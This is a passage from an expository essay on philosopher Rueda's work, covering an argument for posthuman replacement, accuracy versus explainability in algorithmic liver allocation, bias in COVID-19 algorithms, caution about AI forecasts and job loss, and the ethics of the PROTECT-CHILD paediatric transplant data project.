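1. Heritable enhancements could add up over a very long time until humanity's descendants could no longer have viable children with humans. They would then be a new, posthuman species.
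2. People have a duty to benefit others. Savulescu's *principle of procreative beneficence* applies this to parents: if they are going to have a child, they should have the one with the best prospects of a good life.
3. Humanity as a whole intends to have descendants, so it has a similar duty to create the successors with the best prospects.
4. Posthuman lives would be better than human lives, because posthumans would have far more of what people already value, such as health, intelligence and longevity.
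5. Humanity should therefore direct enhancement toward a posthuman existence substantially more valuable than its own. Rueda calls this the *Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity*.
6. From an impartial point of view, what matters is how much well-being there is, whichever species enjoys it.
7. If replacing humans with posthumans would create more well-being, humanity should accept its own extinction.

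The last two steps fit best with classical utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise total happiness. If a posthuman life contained twice as much well-being as a human one, six billion posthumans would have more total well-being than ten billion humans. A utilitarian who counts only the preferences of beings who already exist could reject this conclusion, since posthumans do not exist yet.

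Rueda makes three objections. The first is that posthumans would probably not replace humans completely, and the two groups might come into conflict. The second is that the project would be unfair to the generations who paid for it and to the animals used in research, because posthumans might never exist if, for example, an asteroid or a nuclear war ended the project halfway. A utilitarian can accept both points and still reply that a large enough benefit would outweigh the harms and risks.

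Rueda's remaining objection, which he calls the *alignment problem*, is that humans do not know what posthumans would value. It is his strongest objection because it challenges the claim that posthuman lives would be better. The transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom replies that people can justify the project by what they value now, such as intelligence and health. But Bostrom also says that humans can no more imagine posthuman capacities than a chimpanzee can imagine human ones. Rueda argues that, if so, humans cannot be confident about what would make posthuman lives go well.

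This objection works better against a duty to replace humanity than against particular enhancements. Good health is likely to be useful to beings with very different values, and parents already make decisions for children whose values they cannot predict. Rueda admits that this does not solve the problem that moderate enhancements could add up to a new species without anyone intending it. In *Creating Superhumans, Disrupting Human Nature*, Kornienko (2025) also considers whether genome editing could endanger the human species. Kornienko expects that people will soon be able to edit their future children's DNA, whereas Rueda's argument concerns the very distant future.

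## Fairness in medical AI and caution about AI forecasts

### What hospitals owe the patients they refuse

Hospitals can use algorithms to predict which patients would benefit most from a scarce treatment, such as a donated liver. In *"Just" accuracy?* (2022), Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues argue that accurate predictions are not enough to make the allocation fair, because hospitals owe an explanation to the patients they refuse. Some of the most accurate algorithms make that explanation very hard to give.

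Accuracy here covers two measures, *precision* and *recall*. Suppose an algorithm predicts which transplant patients will die within 90 days. If it flags 40 patients and 30 of them die, its precision is 75 percent. If 50 patients die in all, it has found 30 of the 50, so its recall is 60 percent.

Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain to others why an algorithm produced a given output. A deep neural network may combine so many variables that even its developers can't trace how it reached a result, which is why people call it a black box.

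Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explainability in medicine. Doctors have prescribed aspirin and lithium without fully understanding how they work, because there was good evidence that the drugs were effective. London thinks researchers should judge AI the same way, by testing its accuracy carefully. Demanding explanations could harm patients if it led hospitals to choose a system that is easier to understand but less accurate.

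Rueda and his five co-authors accept that doctors often can't explain why a treatment works. Their reply is about allocation:

1. When there isn't enough of a treatment for everyone, giving it to one patient can mean refusing another, so the decision is a matter of distributive justice.
2. Distributive justice depends on how people reach a decision as well as on its results.
3. A fair procedure has to be transparent and free of unjustified bias, and someone has to answer for it.
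4. If nobody can explain an algorithm's output, nobody can properly check whether the procedure meets these conditions.
5. Accuracy alone therefore can't make the allocation fair, and procedural fairness also requires explainability.

This is why the comparison with lithium doesn't settle the question. A patient who recovers on lithium loses nothing because her doctor can't explain how it works, but a patient who is refused a liver may die as a result, so she has a reason to ask why it went to someone else.

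The idea of a fair procedure owes much to the American philosopher Norman Daniels, who held that institutions should publish their reasons for rationing care and have ways to revise their decisions. Explanations also help establish who is responsible when something goes wrong. Rueda told Vilaça and Trombert that the fault might lie with the engineers, the managers who bought the system, the hospital's directors or the staff who relied on it, a difficulty known as the "problem of many hands".

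Rueda and colleagues think developers of medical AI should aim for both accuracy and explainability. They borrow the economist Amartya Sen's idea of a *comprehensive outcome*, which includes the process that led to a result. Accuracy and explainability don't always conflict. Some medical systems based on capsule networks, a type of neural network, have achieved satisfactory levels of both.

### The example of liver transplants

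For about two decades, most countries have given priority for liver transplants to the patients most likely to die while waiting. Doctors usually estimate this risk with a score called MELD, which uses the patient's creatinine, bilirubin and a measure of blood clotting. If a patient asks why someone else came first, a doctor can point to the values that made the difference.

But MELD does not account for the donor. This matters more now that surgeons also use livers in poorer condition. A patient with a good prognosis who receives a poor liver will probably need another transplant, and a patient with a poor prognosis may die with an excellent liver that could have given someone else many more years.

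The United Kingdom therefore introduced the Transplant Benefit System, which uses 21 variables about the patient and 7 about the donor. It is harder to explain than MELD, but each variable has a linear relationship with the result, so doctors can still work out its weight.

Neural networks can detect nonlinear relationships, such as when a donor's age matters much more for some patients than for others, and researchers expect them to predict deaths in the 90 days after a transplant more accurately. But they don't show how much each variable contributed to a prediction. Developers can remove a patient's ethnicity, occupation and address from the data, but a combination of clinical variables may still carry the same information. Removing those variables too would make the predictions less accurate.

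The example supports the claim that a refused patient may be unable to learn why the algorithm ranked her lower. It gives less support to the claim that opacity prevents people from detecting bias. A hospital can compare an opaque algorithm's errors for men and women, or for rich and poor patients, without knowing how it works. Such a test can show that the algorithm treats a group badly, though it can't show whether this affected a particular patient's case.

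### How much explanation fairness requires

Critics reply that justice in health care has never required people to know how medical tools work. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* includes the objection that patients need good reasons for decisions and a chance to challenge them, and that hospitals can often provide both without explainable tools.

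Rueda and colleagues concede part of this in their practical recommendations. They call explainability an indispensable requirement of procedural fairness, but they allow hospitals to use opaque algorithms in some circumstances. A hospital that does so should be ready to tell patients why it adopted the system, what precautions the developers took against bias, and which ethical criteria guided the allocation. These explanations only partly satisfy the demand for reasons. A patient might learn from them that the hospital gives livers to those likely to keep them longest, but not why the algorithm predicts that she will lose hers early, which she would need to know to point out a mistake.

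They also insist on separating predictions from decisions. An algorithm can estimate how long a liver will last, but people should decide who gets it and justify the choice. This safeguard is limited, because a doctor who can't see why a score is low has little basis for overruling it.

In their view, opacity matters less when there is enough for every patient. If there are three livers and three compatible patients, a hospital can use the most accurate algorithm to match them. However, the patient who gets the worst liver could still reasonably ask for an explanation. So could a patient at risk of dying before her turn when an algorithm decides only the order of access to intensive care.

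Public opinion poses a problem for the argument. Rueda and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people valued both accuracy and interpretability, but tended to give up interpretability when the two conflicted in high-stakes decisions such as allocating scarce treatments. In another study, most members of citizens' juries preferred accuracy for kidney transplants, although they cared more about explanations in criminal justice. Rueda and colleagues reply that majority opinion can't settle an ethical question. That is a fair defence of their principle, but the evidence still weakens their prediction that unexplained allocations could reduce public support for transplantation.

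Finally, they ask hospitals to compare an opaque system with the alternatives, including the harm from not using it. Giving up explanations might not be worth it if a neural network saved only slightly more lives than a linear score, but if it saved many more, refusing to use it would also be hard to justify to the patients who would die without it.

### Accurate predictions that deepen inequality

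In the interview with Vilaça and Trombert, Rueda distinguishes a biased prediction from an accurate one that makes existing inequality worse. A skin cancer algorithm trained mostly on images of white patients will miss melanomas in Black patients. Its predictions are biased, and developers should correct this, for example by training it on more representative images.

An organ allocation algorithm can raise a different problem even when its predictions are correct. Suppose it predicts that one patient would live 15 years with a new liver and another only 11, because the second has other illnesses that result partly from poverty. Giving the liver to the first patient produces four more years of life, but it denies the liver to a patient whose health has already been damaged by poverty. Rueda asks whether this allocation is also biased, and says such algorithms need more thought.

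Neither better data nor an explanation would solve this problem, because the allocation might still be unjust even if the algorithm were perfectly accurate and easy to understand. An explanation would at least show that the hospital has chosen to maximise years of life, so people could argue for another rule, such as giving some weight to disadvantage.

Rueda had already met a version of this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Italian guidelines, quoted in *COVID-19: a plea to protect the older population*, accepted that hospitals might eventually need an age limit for intensive care, in order to save places for people with better chances of survival. Several other guidelines also took age into account, according to Kuylen, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?*

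Rueda's 2020 article with Hannikainen and two other colleagues examined public trust in *categorical* and *comprehensive* triage criteria. A categorical rule might exclude everyone over 80, whereas a comprehensive one would weigh several facts about each patient. In later work on AI, Rueda and colleagues cite his 2021 article on age discrimination in warning that older and poorer patients usually do worse when hospitals ration care by expected benefit.

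With nine co-authors, he also reviewed the research on bias in pandemic algorithms in *Bias in algorithms of AI systems developed for COVID-19* (Delgado, de Manuel et al., 2022). They searched for publications from March 2020 to April 2021 about AI used for contact tracing, and for triage or predicting patients' risk. They identified 1,054 articles, read 134 in full and included 20. Thirteen of these dealt only with contact tracing, three only with triage or risk prediction, and four with both.

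Most of the biases they found came from the data. In one study, researchers sorted COVID-19 patients from several countries into six groups by age, severity and other illnesses. Two groups consisted of data from China and the other four of data from the Philippines. The groups may therefore have reflected differences in how the two countries collected data, as well as differences between patients.

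Delgado and colleagues also found that work on triage rarely considered the social and economic conditions that affect people's health. None of the 20 articles specifically addressed gender bias. Work on contact tracing paid more attention to these conditions. For example, tracing apps depended on smartphones, which only about 80 percent of people in the United States and 45 percent in Brazil had. An app's warning was also of limited use to someone who couldn't afford to stay at home.

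Only seven of the 20 articles concerned triage or risk prediction, and ten were narrative reviews, which are prone to selection bias. The review therefore shows which biases researchers had noticed early in the pandemic, but not how common they were in the algorithms hospitals used. In 2023, Rueda published an article on how to assess and reduce such biases.

### AI forecasts and unemployment

Rueda's most direct public statements about AI in general come from the same interview, which Vilaça and Trombert submitted on 3 October 2024. He called AI revolutionary because, like electricity and the steam engine, it has many uses, but he did not think this made it more ethically important than other disruptive technologies, such as genetic technologies and neurotechnologies. The only exception he suggested was that AI needs more frequent "reality tests" because it gets so much media attention.

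He was especially suspicious of forecasts of artificial general intelligence, AI that would match or exceed human intelligence. He did not rule out such AI, but argued that companies can profit from exaggerated forecasts, which attract money and the limited attention of academics. He therefore considered it an ethical duty to temper the most extreme expectations, and added that another "AI winter", a period of reduced interest and investment, would do no harm.

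His examples include Elon Musk's forecast that fully self-driving cars would exist by 2020 and Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. Simon's prediction took four decades to come true, which supports caution about dates, but he was right about what computers would be able to do. A forecaster's commercial motive is a reason to check a forecast more carefully, but it doesn't show that the forecast is false.

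AI has advanced a great deal since then. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and AI has since solved open problems in research mathematics. Forecasters still disagree widely about when AI might surpass top human experts at almost everything. The AI Futures Project thinks this could happen within a few years, while many other experts expect it to take decades.

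The AI Futures Project is a research group that doesn't sell AI models, so commercial interest can't explain every forecast of short timelines. Rueda's advice to ask who gains from a prediction is still sensible, but progress since 2024 has made it riskier to assume that the boldest predictions are hype.

His later work also criticizes exaggerated language, this time in warnings about AI. In *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) object to vague claims that AI threatens human dignity. The European Union's AI Act uses the word six times without defining it, and ethicists have appealed to dignity both for and against care robots for the elderly. If dignity is a worth that nobody can lose, an AI system can't take it away, although people may use the system to treat someone as if she had none. Rueda and colleagues want critics to name the more specific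 harm, such as discrimination or a loss of autonomy. They admit that people can also use other ethical principles to defend opposite conclusions, so that objection doesn't apply only to dignity.

Rueda told Vilaça and Trombert he worried that people who lose their jobs to AI may lose self-esteem and the respect of others as well as income, because for most of history a person's job has shaped their social standing. He wanted governments to guarantee their economic security, through a universal basic income or other benefits, and to keep such differences in status from coming to seem normal.

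He also said that if societies allow automation to increase, technology companies should pay to prevent the resulting unemployment from causing economic crises. He didn't say how this would work. If a bank replaced its call centre with a chatbot, a government would have to decide whether to charge the bank, which saves the wages, or the company that made the chatbot.

### Generative AI and health data

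Rueda's recent work is more practical. In October 2025 he gave a two-hour workshop on the ethics of using generative AI in research, with practical advice for researchers, according to CSIC. The Institute of Philosophy, which he later joined, organised the workshop.

PROTECT-CHILD, the European project on children's transplants, combines his newer interest in health data with his earlier work on organ allocation. Few children need a transplant, and their records are scattered across hospitals and countries, which makes it hard to learn why some transplants succeed and others fail.

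The project leaves the records at each hospital. Researchers send their analysis to the hospitals, which run it on their own data. In *federated learning*, for example, each hospital trains a copy of an AI model on its own patients and sends the resulting updates to a central system, which combines them with those from the other hospitals. The project also converts clinical data into a common format, which reduces the kind of problem that Delgado and colleagues found in the data from China and the Philippines, though it can't make the participating hospitals' patients representative of all children.

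A pilot study will look for genetic and epigenetic markers that predict how children fare after a liver or kidney transplant. By the end of November 2025, the team had completed its clinical protocol, obtained ethical approval at two of four sites, and run a first demonstration of the analysis across several sites, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. If the pilot succeeds, hospitals may eventually want to use these markers to decide which child gets an organ, and parents could then ask for the same kind of explanation Rueda thinks adult patients deserve.

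Rueda and seven others wrote *Integración de datos para el trasplante pediátrico en el proyecto PROTECT-CHILD* (Molina Morales, Vallès-Poch et al., 2025), a study of the project's ethics. They discuss privacy, the use of AI, the reuse of data that hospitals collected for another purpose, and incidental findings, which are discoveries that researchers weren't looking for. They argue that the ethical tensions depend on whether one starts from clinical ethics or public health ethics.

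Suppose a researcher studying transplants finds that a child has a genetic variant that greatly increases the risk of cancer in adulthood. The child's doctor would have a strong reason to tell the family. There is also a public health reason to keep the data untraceable to individuals, so that families continue to trust the project and other children benefit from the research.
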